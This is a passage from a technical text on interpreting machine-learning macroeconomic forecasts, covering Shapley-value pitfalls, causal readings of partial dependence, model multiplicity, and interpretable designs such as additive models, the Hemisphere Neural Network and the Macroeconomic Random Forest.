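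Their estimator adds two corrections to the average. One offsets errors in the estimated Shapley values, and the other uses the model's forecast errors to offset mistakes in the model. These corrections break down at zero, where the absolute value has a kink, so they replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(c|\phi|)$, which is almost the same except near zero, and let $c$ grow with the sample size. This gives an ordinary confidence interval for the mean absolute Shapley value. If the true importance is zero, the estimated standard error shrinks to zero and the interval becomes unreliable. They therefore set a minimum standard error, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

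Two of their assumptions are a problem for macroeconomic forecasters. One is that the observations are independent. The other limits how strongly the predictors can depend on each other, because the marginal value function combines values from different rows and the data must contain enough similar combinations. For two normally distributed predictors, this second assumption fails once their correlation reaches 0.5. Many pairs of series in FRED-MD are more strongly correlated than that, as are most series and their own lags.

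RuleSHAP, a method designed for epidemiological data, turns an ensemble of trees into a list of if-then rules and fits a Bayesian regression that shrinks the coefficients of most rules towards zero. The regression gives a range of plausible coefficients, and therefore a range for each Shapley value on each date. A forecaster using it would be explaining the rule-based regression, not a separately fitted random forest, and would still have to allow for the correlation between neighbouring months.

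## Checking whether an attribution answers the question asked

A forecaster can compute an attribution correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The usual mistakes are to read a Shapley value as a slope, a zero attribution as proof that a predictor is irrelevant, a fitted curve as a fact about the economy, or one model's attributions as the only ones consistent with the data.

### A Shapley value is not a slope

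Suppose a model forecasts $x^2$ from a single predictor $x$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The average forecast is 1/3. At $x = 0.5$ the forecast is 0.25, so the Shapley value of $x$ is 0.25 − 0.333 = −0.083. The minus sign means that the forecast is below average, not that a higher $x$ would lower it. Raising $x$ to 0.6 increases the forecast to 0.36.

The table compares this model with two others at the same point.

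| Model | Average forecast | Forecast at $x=0.5$ | Shapley value | Forecast if $x$ rises a little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0.333 | 0.25 | −0.083 | rises |
| $-x/6$ | 0 | −0.083 | −0.083 | falls |
| $x^2$ for positive $x$, otherwise 0 | 0.167 | 0.25 | +0.083 | rises |

At $x = 0.5$, the models $x^2$ and $-x/6$ have the same Shapley value, although $x^2$ increases with $x$ there and $-x/6$ decreases. The model that is zero for negative $x$ is identical to $x^2$ near 0.5, but its Shapley value has the opposite sign because the Shapley value subtracts the average forecast, which depends on the model's values far from 0.5.

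Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such examples always exist under three conditions:

1. The attributions add up to the forecast minus the baseline, and in an additive model each predictor's attribution depends only on its own function. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients both qualify. Conditional Shapley values don't when predictors are correlated, since they can give credit to a predictor whose function is zero.
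2. The background data contain some values of the predictor outside the neighbourhood that the reader asks about. One past date is enough.
3. The class of models that the forecaster might have estimated is rich. It has to include functions that behave in any given way near today's value and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks can represent such functions.

Under these conditions, every combination of behaviour near today's value and attribution number occurs in some model in the class. Suppose a reader uses a rule based on the attribution to judge whether the forecast rises with a predictor, and the rule recognises every rising model at least 70 percent of the time. The rule then also calls some falling model rising at least 70 percent of the time. A reader who ignored the attribution and called 70 percent of models rising at random would do equally well.

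The theorem requires a rich set of candidate models, but the fitted model can be very simple, as the ones in the table are. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead describes the theorem as a result about models with many linear pieces, which an additive explanation could hardly be expected to capture. The paper also shows that attributions to single predictors can fail when a model has just one group of correlated predictors, and uses this result to argue for attributing to groups.

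The theorem does not apply if the forecaster knows that the model is linear, because dividing a marginal Shapley value by the predictor's deviation from its mean then gives the coefficient. It also covers only a reader who sees the attributions for one date and nothing else. Someone who also saw that the Shapley value of $x^2$ at 0.6 is +0.027 could tell that the curve is rising. The theorem does not show that the attribution is wrong as an account of why the forecast differs from the average.

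It is also a worst-case result, but misleading cases need not be rare. For forecasts of the form $ax^2 - x$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 0.6, the slope at $x = 1$ is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, but the Shapley value there is positive only when $a$ exceeds 2.5. If $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, the signs disagree 30 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25 to 50 percent for a wider family of such curves.

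They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one predictor at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it moved much. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted these results little better than chance in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, the model's slope at the test point sometimes did much better, as expected for a question about small changes. None of the datasets was a time series, but the networks were small and ordinary.

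The remedy is to compute the model's forecasts under the change being asked about. For a change in one predictor, the ICE curve for the relevant date does this with about 20 forecasts. But Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting whether a model responds to any joint change in ten predictors can take about 20,000 evaluations, even with a known limit on how steep the model can be.

### A zero does not mean that a predictor is irrelevant

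In the small model, suppose expectations $e$ are −2, tightness $g$ is 2, and the two are independent. The forecast is 2 − 2 + 1 − 2 = −1, which is 3 points below the average.

| Order in which the values become known | Credit to $e$ | Credit to $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations, then tightness | −2 | −1 |
| Tightness, then expectations | −4 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −3 | 0 |

Tightness gets an attribution of zero, but the forecast would rise from −1 to 0 if the labour market returned to normal. A tight labour market adds a point on its own but takes a point away when expectations are very low, because the interaction term is then negative. These two effects cancel in the attribution.

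Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trace such cancellation to the value function. Adding a predictor to a coalition cannot lower its value when Shapley values divide up explained variance, but it can raise or lower the value when they divide up a forecast. A forecaster can report the average size of these changes, ignoring their sign, next to the Shapley value. Here that average would be 1 for tightness, and it can be calculated from the coalition values already used for the Shapley value.

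An attribution can also be zero without any cancellation. If the forecast is $x_1x_2$, with independent predictors that both average zero, and today $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$, every coalition has a value of zero, so both attributions are zero. Yet raising $x_1$ by one unit would raise the forecast by 3. In 2020 Elizabeth Kumar and three coauthors published examples in which, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, exact Shapley values clash with human intuition. The zeros in the product example can be defended because today's forecast equals the average, so there is no deviation to attribute. But they would mislead someone who wants to know what would move the forecast.

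A predictor can have a large attribution even when it is inactive. For example, suppose a model adds up wages and rents when inflation is low, and energy and import prices when it is high. A separate predictor indicates the regime, each regime covers half of the past dates, and all the predictors are independent with mean zero. In a low-inflation month, the energy price has no effect on the forecast. But its Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which the predictors can become known, and in half of them the energy price becomes known before the regime. The high-inflation equation then still has a weight of one half, so the energy price contributes half its value. Averaged over all orders, its Shapley value is a quarter of its value, while the Shapley value of wages is three quarters of theirs. If wages are at 0.2 and energy prices at 0.9, energy prices get a larger Shapley value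 (0.225) than wages (0.15).

Amoukou and Brunel tested a model of this form, with two active predictors on each date. On average, only 41 percent of the active predictors were among the two with the largest Shapley values. That figure probably overstates the problem. With weights of three quarters and one quarter and the uniform distributions they used, about 80 percent of the active predictors would rank in the top two by exact Shapley value, so some of the shortfall must come from how they estimated or scored the Shapley values.

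Their own method, R-LOCO, found 97 percent. It fits models with and without each predictor, groups the dates on which leaving the predictor out raises the error by similar amounts, and gives each date its group's average. With 269 quarters the groups would be small, and the numbers measure each predictor's effect on accuracy instead of its contribution to the forecast.

Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva have raised a similar objection for classifiers, which predict a category. They call a predictor relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of predictors whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the others take. They constructed classifiers in which irrelevant predictors get credit and relevant ones get none. The energy price above is irrelevant in this sense, since the regime, wages and rents together determine the forecast.

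One can reply that a guarantee and an average are different standards. A predictor that matters only in one combination of values in a million can be relevant by the guarantee standard, but a forecaster would not want to give it much credit. The credit to energy prices measures how much someone who did not yet know the regime would revise the forecast on learning those prices. The objection still applies to anyone who uses Shapley values to list the inputs that the output depends on today. For that list, the forecaster should vary each predictor and see whether the forecast moves.

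### The model is not the economy

Partial dependence describes what the fitted equation does when someone changes its inputs. Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie pointed out that the formula also appears in causal inference. Let $Y(v)$ be the outcome that would follow if someone set predictor $j$ to $v$. Under certain conditions,

$$E[Y(v)] = E\Big[E\left[Y \mid X_j = v, X_{-j}\right]\Big]$$

The inner expectation is the best possible forecast from all the predictors. If the fitted model is close to it, the right-hand side is the partial dependence plot, and the plot shows the average causal effect.

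*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* requires that none of the other predictors be an effect of predictor $j$, and that together they block every path by which some other cause could link predictor $j$ to the outcome. Macroeconomic models can easily violate either condition.

Suppose oil prices raise both inflation and inflation expectations, and expectations have no effect of their own. Inflation is $2 + o$, where $o$ is the oil price with variance 1, and expectations are $o$ plus independent noise with variance 0.25. A model that has only expectations will forecast inflation with a slope of 0.8, although lowering expectations would not change inflation. Adding oil prices to the model corrects this by reducing the slope on expectations to zero. But adding a predictor can also hide a real effect. Suppose a one-point rise in interest rates lowers demand by one unit, which lowers inflation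 by half a point, and rates have no other effect on inflation. A model that includes both rates and demand has a flat partial dependence plot for rates, because it attributes the whole effect to demand.

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, list further assumptions of this kind of analysis, including overlap and consistency. Overlap means that every value of the predictor can occur alongside the observed values of the other predictors. Consistency means that the outcome when someone sets the predictor to a value is the same as the outcome observed when that value occurs. They note that data alone cannot rule out a missing common cause.

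*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum 2026) can be checked against these conditions. It forecasts Canadian inflation from twelve lags each of inflation and the unemployment rate, plus indicators for the calendar month, using 172 months of data from January 2012 to April 2026. For the one-month horizon, Agyekum fits boosted trees to the whole sample, plots the Shapley value of last month's unemployment rate against the rate itself, and interprets the smoothed curve as a data-driven counterpart to the Phillips curve. The curve is roughly flat between 5 and 6.5 percent unemployment and then falls, reaching −0.25 to −0.30 points when unemployment is above 10 percent.

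- **Missing causes.** The model contains no oil prices, interest rates, exchange rates or pandemic restrictions. The closures of 2020 raised unemployment and depressed spending at the same time, so the steep part of the curve may largely reflect the closures.
- **Effects among the predictors.** The earlier lags cannot be effects of last month's unemployment, so this condition mostly holds. But holding them fixed means that the curve describes a change in unemployment lasting one month, and a Phillips curve usually concerns a lasting one.
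- **Overlap.** Unemployment exceeded 10 percent only in a few months of 2020. Agyekum draws separate curves by period and omits the pandemic for lack of observations. The counts for the other three periods add up to 159, which is the entire estimation sample, although the pandemic period covers ten months by the study's own dates. It is therefore unclear how many months lie behind the steep part.
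- **Consistency.** Nobody sets unemployment directly. A central bank that raises interest rates and a government that closes shops can produce the same unemployment rate with different effects on inflation.
- **A good model.** At the one-month horizon, the boosted trees had an out-of-sample root mean squared error of 0.92 points, against 0.49 for a linear model that uses only past inflation. In-sample they explained 99.9 percent of the variation, which suggests heavy overfitting. They were much better than the linear model at twelve months, with errors of 0.94 and 3.32, but Agyekum did not explain the forecasts at that horizon.

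Other tests in the study support this. Past unemployment did not significantly improve a linear forecast of inflation at any lag from one to twelve months, while past inflation helped forecast unemployment at lags of one and two months. When Agyekum reversed the exercise and forecast unemployment from inflation, the Shapley values again showed a negative relationship. The two series are evidently related, but finding a negative relationship in both directions doesn't show which one drives the other.

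Agyekum states that the curve is not a causal estimate and that its steep part rests on a few pandemic observations. So the study supports the narrower description that the model forecast lower inflation after the very high unemployment of 2020 and otherwise relied mostly on past inflation. A forecaster who wants a causal interpretation should first write down which predictors cause which, and check that the model includes the common causes and leaves out the effects.

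### Other models may forecast equally well

When two predictors always have the same value, equations with identical forecasts can have very different marginal attributions. If both predictors equal 1 and have means of 0, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0 for the equation $x_1$, but 3 and −2 for $3x_1 - 2x_2$. A forecaster using the second equation would report that $x_2$ lowers the forecast by 2 points.

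The same problem can arise with real series that are similar but not identical. Suppose the true equation is $x_1$ plus noise with variance 1, and the two predictors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ has a variance of only 0.02. An estimated equation of $1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ adds half of that difference to the forecast, which adds 0.005 to the error variance and raises the root mean squared error by a quarter of one percent. A forecaster could not detect that increase with a few hundred months of data, but the attributions at (1, 1) change from 1 and 0 to 1.5 and −0.5.

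The remedy is to explain several models. The forecaster sets an error margin in advance, such as 2 percent above the lowest out-of-sample error, and computes attributions for every model within it. The models should differ in algorithm, in random seed and in which of several similar series they contain. A conclusion that holds for all of them is about the data, but one that holds for only a single model should be reported as specific to that model. In the example, the two credits always add up to 1, so the conclusion that the pair raises the forecast by one point holds for every model.

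Agreement between two models' attributions is informative only if the attributions could have differed. Agyekum repeated the unemployment analysis with a random forest, and its Shapley values had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the boosted trees. Both models are built from trees and use the same two series, so both would attribute the effect of a missing third series to the same lags.

### Tests on a system with known equations

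With economic data, nobody knows the correct attribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a system for which it can be calculated, Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a model of heated fluid. The system's state, three numbers, circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Near a crossing, a tiny change in the starting point can decide which lobe the state ends up in.

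Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network on a long simulation to forecast the state a quarter of a time unit ahead. The network explained 99.99 percent of the variation in the test data. They applied seven explanation methods to it and compared the results with references calculated from the true equations. They used three references because the methods calculate different quantities: the slope of the true future state with respect to each input, that slope multiplied by the input's value, and the slope added up along a path from the average state to the current one.

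The methods fell into three families that matched the references. At 500 points, the sizes of the attributions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own family (leaving out one method that discards negative contributions), but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for a different family. The signed slopes were almost uncorrelated with the slopes multiplied by the inputs. These results confirm on a realistic network that a slope and a contribution can both be right but only weakly related, as the arithmetic in the $x^2$ example shows. Shapley values belonged to the family with the path-based reference, but a perfect match was not expected because that reference follows one path from the average state, whereas Shapley values average over coalitions.

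In this comparison, six of the seven methods had smaller errors relative to the matching reference near the crossing, where the true system responds much more strongly to some changes than to others. The rank correlation between attribution error and this imbalance ranged from −0.46 to −0.80. The network's forecasts were slightly worse there, with a rank correlation of +0.23 between forecast error and the imbalance. The attributions therefore matched the physics least closely in the calm regions, where the forecasts were best.

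Higgs and colleagues explain that small mistakes do not grow in a calm region, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well there. Near the crossing it cannot forecast well unless it has learned how the state responds. The errors in the attributions thus come at least partly from what the network learned, and the attribution methods may describe the network correctly. Economic forecasters face a similar problem when inflation barely moves for a decade. Many models will forecast it well, so their accuracy is weak evidence that their attributions reflect how inflation works. It makes sense to compare candidate models over turbulent periods as well as over the whole sample.

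The experiment was also favourable because the network had three inputs, no noise and more than 100,000 training points. The references require known equations, but forecasters can still borrow the idea by simulating data from a small economic model whose equations they know, with as many dates and as much correlation as their own panel, and running their whole procedure on it. If the attributions miss the drivers in the simulation, forecasters have no reason to trust them on the real data.

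Many published evaluations alter the predictors with the highest attributions and check that this changes the output more than altering the others does. Higgs and colleagues warn that in a physical system this breaks the links between variables, and they suggest altering coherent groups together. They also question the common requirement that similar inputs should have similar explanations, because near a tipping point a small change in the input can produce a very different outcome.

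### Tests with people

A correct attribution may still not help its reader. The main finding of Oliveira e Silva and colleagues was that eight variants of Shapley values made reviewers more confident but no more accurate. To isolate the effect of the explanation, they showed each participant cases with different variants and some cases with no explanation, in random order and without saying which variant was on the screen. The screen always showed a risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and a short text. Participants judged whether each case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

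The table shows odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, it means an average rating.

| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each missing predictor drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Missing predictors set to their means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
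| Missing predictors set to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the effects on accuracy was statistically significant, but the estimates were imprecise. For the conditional variant, the standard error implies an odds ratio between about 0.7 and 1.4. If reviewers were right 70 percent of the time without an explanation, they could have been right anywhere from about 61 to 77 percent of the time with one. The increase in confidence is better established, and it was largest for the conditional variant.

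To show explanations instantly, the study trained neural networks to approximate each variant's attributions, which weakens the comparison between variants. The network identified the top predictor correctly in 80 percent of cases for the marginal variant and 63 percent for the conditional variant, so some of the confidence that conditional explanations inspired was in the wrong predictor. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and several of the researchers work for Feedzai, the company whose fraud-detection data and review system the study used.

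The researchers also checked whether standard numerical scores for explanations, such as how few predictors receive most of the credit, predicted what people thought of the explanations. None of the scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated the credit on few predictors were associated with lower confidence. A forecaster therefore can't use such scores to choose a chart for a policy committee.

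The study measured whether people made better decisions, not whether they understood the bars. A forecaster can test understanding with little effort before publishing a chart, by asking a few intended readers a question whose answer can be computed from the model. In the forecast of −1 above, the bar for tightness has a length of zero. If readers say that a return to a normal labour market would leave this forecast unchanged, the chart needs a second panel showing that the forecast would rise to 0.

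## Models whose attributions come with the estimation

The methods described so far explain a model after it has been fitted, because its equation is too complex to interpret directly. A forecaster can avoid much of this work by restricting the model before fitting it, so that the fitted equation is a sum of contributions. These restrictions affect the explanation, so readers need to know which parts of it come from the data and which from the modeller's choices.

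### Additive models with learned curves

The simplest design is an additive model with one curve per predictor. The modeller imposes additivity and estimates the shape of each curve. Once the curves are centred, their heights at the predictors' current values are the marginal Shapley values, so the forecaster doesn't need to sample coalitions.

Statisticians traditionally fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The algorithm estimates one predictor's curve from whatever the other curves leave unexplained, moves on to the next predictor, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing. Boosting also produces an additive model if each tree splits on only one predictor, because the trees that use a predictor add up to its curve. Component-wise boosting tries one small tree per predictor at every step and keeps only the one that reduces the error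 most, and many predictors therefore never enter the model.

The explainable boosting machine, which researchers at Microsoft developed, takes a tiny step for each predictor in turn, so it splits the attribution about equally between two nearly identical price indices, whereas component-wise boosting may assign all of it to one. Neural additive models use a small neural network for each predictor's curve and train all the networks together. Buckmann and Potjagailo report that neural additive models perform about as well as additive models built from boosted trees.

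An additive model rules out interactions, and what this costs depends on the correlation between the predictors. If $e$ and $g$ are independent, the best additive approximation to the small model is $2 + e + 0.5g$, which misses one sixth of the forecast's variance. If they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the best approximation is

$$2.4 + e + 0.5g + 0.244(e^2-1) + 0.244(g^2-1)$$

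The approximation leaves only 0.8 percent of the variance unexplained. Expectations and tightness are now usually high together or low together, so the squared terms can approximate the product. When both are 2, the approximation gives 6.86 and the small model gives 7, but when $e = 2$ and $g = -2$, the approximation gives 4.86 and the small model gives 1.

The usual test of the additivity restriction compares the additive model's out-of-sample accuracy with that of an unrestricted model. With a few hundred months of data, this test could not detect a 0.8 percent loss of accuracy. If the additive model does equally well, it is good enough for the usual combinations of predictors, but the predictors may still interact. On standard machine-learning datasets, additive models often do worse than random forests and boosting. Buckmann and Potjagailo consider it an open question whether this holds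 for economic series, where samples are small and the restriction may prevent overfitting.

### Centring the interaction terms

A modeller who wants some interactions can add terms that each depend on a pair of predictors. The explainable boosting machine fits a curve for each predictor, ranks the pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, then fits a surface for each of the highest-ranked pairs, up to a number the modeller chooses. The reader can inspect each surface as a coloured map.

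These terms create a new problem, because a pair term can absorb the single curves. Suppose the algorithm returns the equation

$$1 + 0.5(e+1)(g+2)$$

Multiplying this out gives exactly the small model, $2 + e + 0.5g + 0.5eg$. But before expansion, the equation has no curve for either predictor, and its pair term is 6 when both predictors are 2. The two versions make identical forecasts, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

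The standard solution is to require the pair term to average zero over $g$ at every value of $e$, and over $e$ at every value of $g$. Averaging $0.5(e+1)(g+2)$ over $g$ gives $e + 1$, so $e$ goes to the curve for expectations and 1 to the constant. That leaves $0.5(e+1)g$. Its average over $e$ is $0.5g$, which goes to the curve for tightness, leaving $0.5eg$ as the pair term.

The analyst must also choose which distribution to average over. The calculation above used the overall distribution of each predictor. Averaging instead over the values of $g$ that usually accompany a given $e$ moves most of the interaction into the single curves. The table shows how the forecast of 7 is divided when the correlation is 0.8.

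| Pair term | Constant | $e$ | $g$ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not centred | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Averages zero over the overall distributions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Averages zero given the other predictor | 2.40 | 2.73 | 1.73 | 0.14 |

This is another form of the choice between the marginal and conditional value functions. An attribution from the model's own equation therefore still depends on a convention, and the forecaster should state which one the software uses.

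### The Hemisphere Neural Network

An additive model with 980 predictors has 980 curves, which is too many to read. Buckmann and Potjagailo's "blockwise additive model" instead sums over groups of predictors and allows interactions only within a group.

Goulet Coulombe's Hemisphere Neural Network produces attributions for US inflation as part of its estimation. It is based on a Phillips curve in which inflation depends on expectations, commodity prices and the output gap (how far the economy is running above or below capacity). Economists can't observe the gap or the expectations directly, so Goulet Coulombe sorts the data into four groups and uses a separate sub-network to condense each group into one number per quarter.

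| Group | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Long-run expectations | a time trend |
| Short-run expectations | surveys of forecasters and households, past inflation, price indices, a time trend |
| Real activity | labour market, industrial production, national accounts, a time trend |
| Commodities | oil, gas and metal prices, a time trend |

The forecast is the sum of the four numbers. The network has more than two million parameters, and the main estimates use about 240 quarters of data, from 1960 to 2019. Each run trains on 85 percent of the quarters, drawn in blocks of six, and ends when the error on the other 15 percent stops falling.

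Economists usually estimate a gap from GDP or unemployment first and then use it to explain inflation. Here the algorithm estimates all the sub-networks together by minimising inflation forecast errors. The real activity component is therefore the summary of the activity data that best helps to predict inflation, given the other groups. The data determine only the sum of the four components' levels, so Goulet Coulombe sets three components to average zero and assigns the remaining level to the fourth, long-run expectations.

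The main restriction is separability, the assumption that the groups do not interact. It would rule out the interaction between expectations and tightness in the small model, since they belong to different groups. If the two were strongly correlated, a separable network could still forecast well, but it would divide the interaction's effect between the two groups without revealing the interaction.

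Goulet Coulombe proposes to test separability by fitting an ordinary, fully connected network to the same data and comparing its forecasts with those of the separable network. If the separable network does at least as well, the restriction removes more noise than useful flexibility. According to Buckmann and Potjagailo, Bianchi and coauthors found in 2021 that a separable network forecast US bond returns at least as well as an unrestricted one. As with additive models, the test has little power when the groups are strongly correlated. It can show that separating the groups does not make the forecasts worse, but it can't confirm that the "real activity" number measures slack in the economy.

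### Separating the gap from its coefficient

In the basic version, the contribution of real activity is the gap multiplied by its coefficient, and the data do not determine the two separately. A contribution of 1.2 points could be a gap of 3 with a coefficient of 0.4, a gap of 1.5 with a coefficient of 0.8, or a gap of −3 with a coefficient of −0.4. The distinction matters to policymakers because a small contribution can mean either that the economy has no slack or that slack no longer affects inflation.

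The factorized version separates the two by allowing the coefficients to depend only on the date:

$$\hat\pi_{t+1} = h(t) + \theta(t)\,s_t + \gamma(t)\,a_t + \zeta(t)\,c_t$$

Here $s_t$, $a_t$ and $c_t$ are the outputs of the sub-networks for short-run expectations, activity and commodities, which no longer include the time trend. The functions $\theta$, $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ are small networks whose only input is the date, and $h(t)$ is long-run expectations. Taking absolute values keeps the coefficients from being negative, which rules out the combination of −3 and −0.4. To fix the scale, Goulet Coulombe gives the gap $a_t$ the same standard deviation as the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) output gap.

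Under these restrictions, the coefficient is not evidence that a stronger economy raises inflation, because the modeller imposed that sign. It is also not evidence that the Phillips curve gets steeper when the economy overheats. The coefficient cannot rise with tightness, so if the true effect grows with the square of tightness, the estimated gap has to take on the squared shape. The data still determine how the product of the coefficient and the gap moves over time and, given the restrictions, how much of that movement is slow enough to depend on the date alone. In the 2022 estimates, the coefficient fell sharply in the early 1980s and recovered from the 2000s, whereas many earlier studies had found a long decline.

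The network also attributed more of past inflation to real activity than standard regressions do. When Goulet Coulombe replaced all the activity data with the CBO's output gap and refitted the model, its estimated contribution stayed close to that in a standard regression, except after the recessions of 1981–82 and 2008–09. Most of the difference therefore comes from the richer activity data and the way the network combines them.

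The fitting procedure shrinks each predictor's effect a little, so a group with 400 series would otherwise start with much more influence than a group with 10. Goulet Coulombe divides each standardized predictor by the square root of the number of predictors in its group, which gives every group the same influence before the data have any effect.

### Uncertainty bands for the contributions

A network this large can fit the quarters it trains on almost perfectly, so its contributions for those quarters would partly reflect noise. Goulet Coulombe therefore fits the network 300 times, each time to a random 85 percent of the sample, drawn in blocks of a year and a half. For each quarter, he uses only the out-of-bag contributions, which come from the roughly 45 runs that left that quarter out. He reports their average as the contribution and uses their spread to give a 68 percent band. All 300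 runs take about an hour on a laptop.

With 45 runs, only about seven lie beyond each end of a band, so the ends are imprecise. The bands are probably somewhat too narrow, because the predictors include averages over eight quarters and the omitted blocks are only six quarters long. Most importantly, the bands leave out uncertainty about the groups, separability and the assumption that coefficients depend only on the date. A forecaster can get some idea of that uncertainty by moving doubtful series to another group and refitting.

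Later work has extended the design to boosted trees. Buckmann and Potjagailo describe a 2025 model of UK inflation that builds up to 200 trees for each of five blocks, which cover trend inflation, global demand, global supply, domestic demand and domestic supply. Because the same kind of indicator can reflect either demand or supply, the model also restricts the direction of each effect. For example, stronger activity can only raise the demand contribution. The model's forecasts were as accurate as those of a random forest and ordinary boosted trees. The signs of the effects are also assumed here rather than estimated. Refitting the model without these restrictions would show whether they make the forecasts worse.

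Neither model explains what happens inside a block. Buckmann and Potjagailo suggest doing so with Shapley values, which are easier to interpret when all the series in the block concern the same economic driver.

### The Macroeconomic Random Forest

Goulet Coulombe (2019), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, keeps a small linear equation and lets its coefficients vary:

$$y_t = X_t\beta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta_t = F(S_t)$$

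$X_t$ contains a constant and a few predictors, such as the last two values of the target. $S_t$ contains everything that might change the coefficients, including more than 200 economic series, their lags and the date. $F$ is a random forest. The contribution of a predictor in $X_t$ is its coefficient at date $t$ times its value.

The small model has this form because it can be written as $(2 + 0.5g) + (1 + 0.5g)e$, which is linear in expectations, with a constant and slope that both depend on the labour market. If $e$ and $g$ are independent, a tree that splits the months at $g = 0$ and fits a line to each half gets a slope of about 1.4 in tight labour markets and 0.6 in slack ones. Further splits bring the slopes closer to $1 + 0.5g$.

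To grow a tree, the algorithm tries many candidate predictors $j$ from $S_t$ and thresholds $c$, fits a separate regression on each side of the split, and chooses the split with the smallest total error:

$$\min_{j,c}\left[\min_{\beta_1}\sum_t w_{1t}(y_t - X_t\beta_1)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta_1\rVert^2 + \min_{\beta_2}\sum_t w_{2t}(y_t - X_t\beta_2)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2\right]$$

The penalty $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients towards zero, which helps when a group contains few quarters. The weights $w$ smooth the coefficients over time, so neighbouring quarters have similar coefficients, as one would expect if economic conditions last for more than a quarter. Quarters in the group have a weight of 1, quarters next to them have a weight of $\zeta$, which is less than 1, and quarters two steps away have a weight of $\zeta^2$. If a group contains only quarters 10 and 11, quarters 9 and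 12 get $\zeta$ and quarters 8 and 13 get $\zeta^2$. Setting $\zeta$ to zero removes the smoothing.

The forest averages the coefficients over many trees, each grown on a random selection of two-year blocks. As in the network, the estimate for a quarter uses only trees that did not train on the quarters around it, and the spread across trees gives an uncertainty band.

If $X_t$ contains only the constant, and there is no penalty or smoothing, the model is an ordinary random forest. If the coefficients never change, it is a linear regression. The forecaster can therefore test the design by comparing the model's accuracy with that of both special cases. In tests on US data from 2003 to 2014, a version with two lags of unemployment and two common factors cut the root mean squared error for unemployment by 25 to 30 percent relative to an autoregression. The coefficient on the factor that summarises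 forward-looking indicators, such as building permits and interest-rate spreads, nearly doubled before recessions. A linear regression averages the two regimes, so it gives these indicators too much weight in calm times and too little before a downturn.

For inflation, an ordinary forest with suitably averaged lags did slightly better. The estimates show that inflation's dependence on its own past had almost disappeared by the test period, so the linear part contributed little. Nearly all of the forecast came from the varying constant, so the built-in attribution explained almost nothing.

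### The coefficients still need explaining

Even when the linear part works well, the attribution depends on which predictors the modeller put in it. With expectations in the linear part, the small model's forecast of 7 splits into a constant of 3 and a contribution of 2 × 2 = 4 from expectations. With tightness there instead, the equation is $(2 + e) + (0.5 + 0.5e)g$, and the forecast splits into a constant of 4 and a contribution of 3 from tightness. In both cases, the contribution of the predictor in the linear part includes the whole interaction. If both predictors are in the linear part, the interaction can go into either coefficient.

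If expectations added 4 points because their coefficient was 2, a reader will also want to know why it was 2. The cause is the labour market, but the fitted model computes the coefficient with a forest that has hundreds of inputs. Goulet Coulombe explains the coefficient with two post-hoc tools. The first measures how much each input in $S_t$ matters for a given coefficient. The second is a surrogate tree, a single small tree fitted to the coefficient's estimated path.

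For the unemployment equation, a surrogate tree reduces the constant to two states, separated by the growth of private employment. Unemployment tends to rise in one and fall in the other. Goulet Coulombe admits that this version is crude, and a further split on a measure of business debt adds a third state. The design replaces the problem of explaining a forecast with the easier one of explaining a few coefficients, each with an economic meaning.

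The modeller also has to choose the linear part before seeing how well it works. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, calls this a gamble and lets the algorithm choose instead. At each boosting step, the algorithm fits a small tree and a straight line in whichever predictor, out of a random selection, is most correlated with the remaining errors. It then adds whichever of the two gives the smaller error on observations left out of that step. The lines for each predictor add up to a coefficient, and the forecast is the sum of a linear part and a tree part.

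In tests on US data from 2007 to 2019, the error in forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead was 33 percent lower than that of an autoregression, mainly because of the linear part. Initial claims for unemployment benefit entered almost entirely through that part, as did building permits in forecasts of housing starts. The linear part made several forecasts worse after the pandemic. After the interest-rate rises of 2022, series such as the production of nondurable materials pointed to a recession that did not come. The decomposition showed where these errors came from. But the tree part is still an ordinary boosted model, so it needs post-hoc attribution.

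### Attribution to past dates

A forecast can also be divided among the past dates in the training data. This approach uses the fact that many estimated forecasts are weighted sums of past outcomes, and it does not restrict the model. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that macroeconomic datasets have many predictors but few dates, and that readers already know what happened on those dates.

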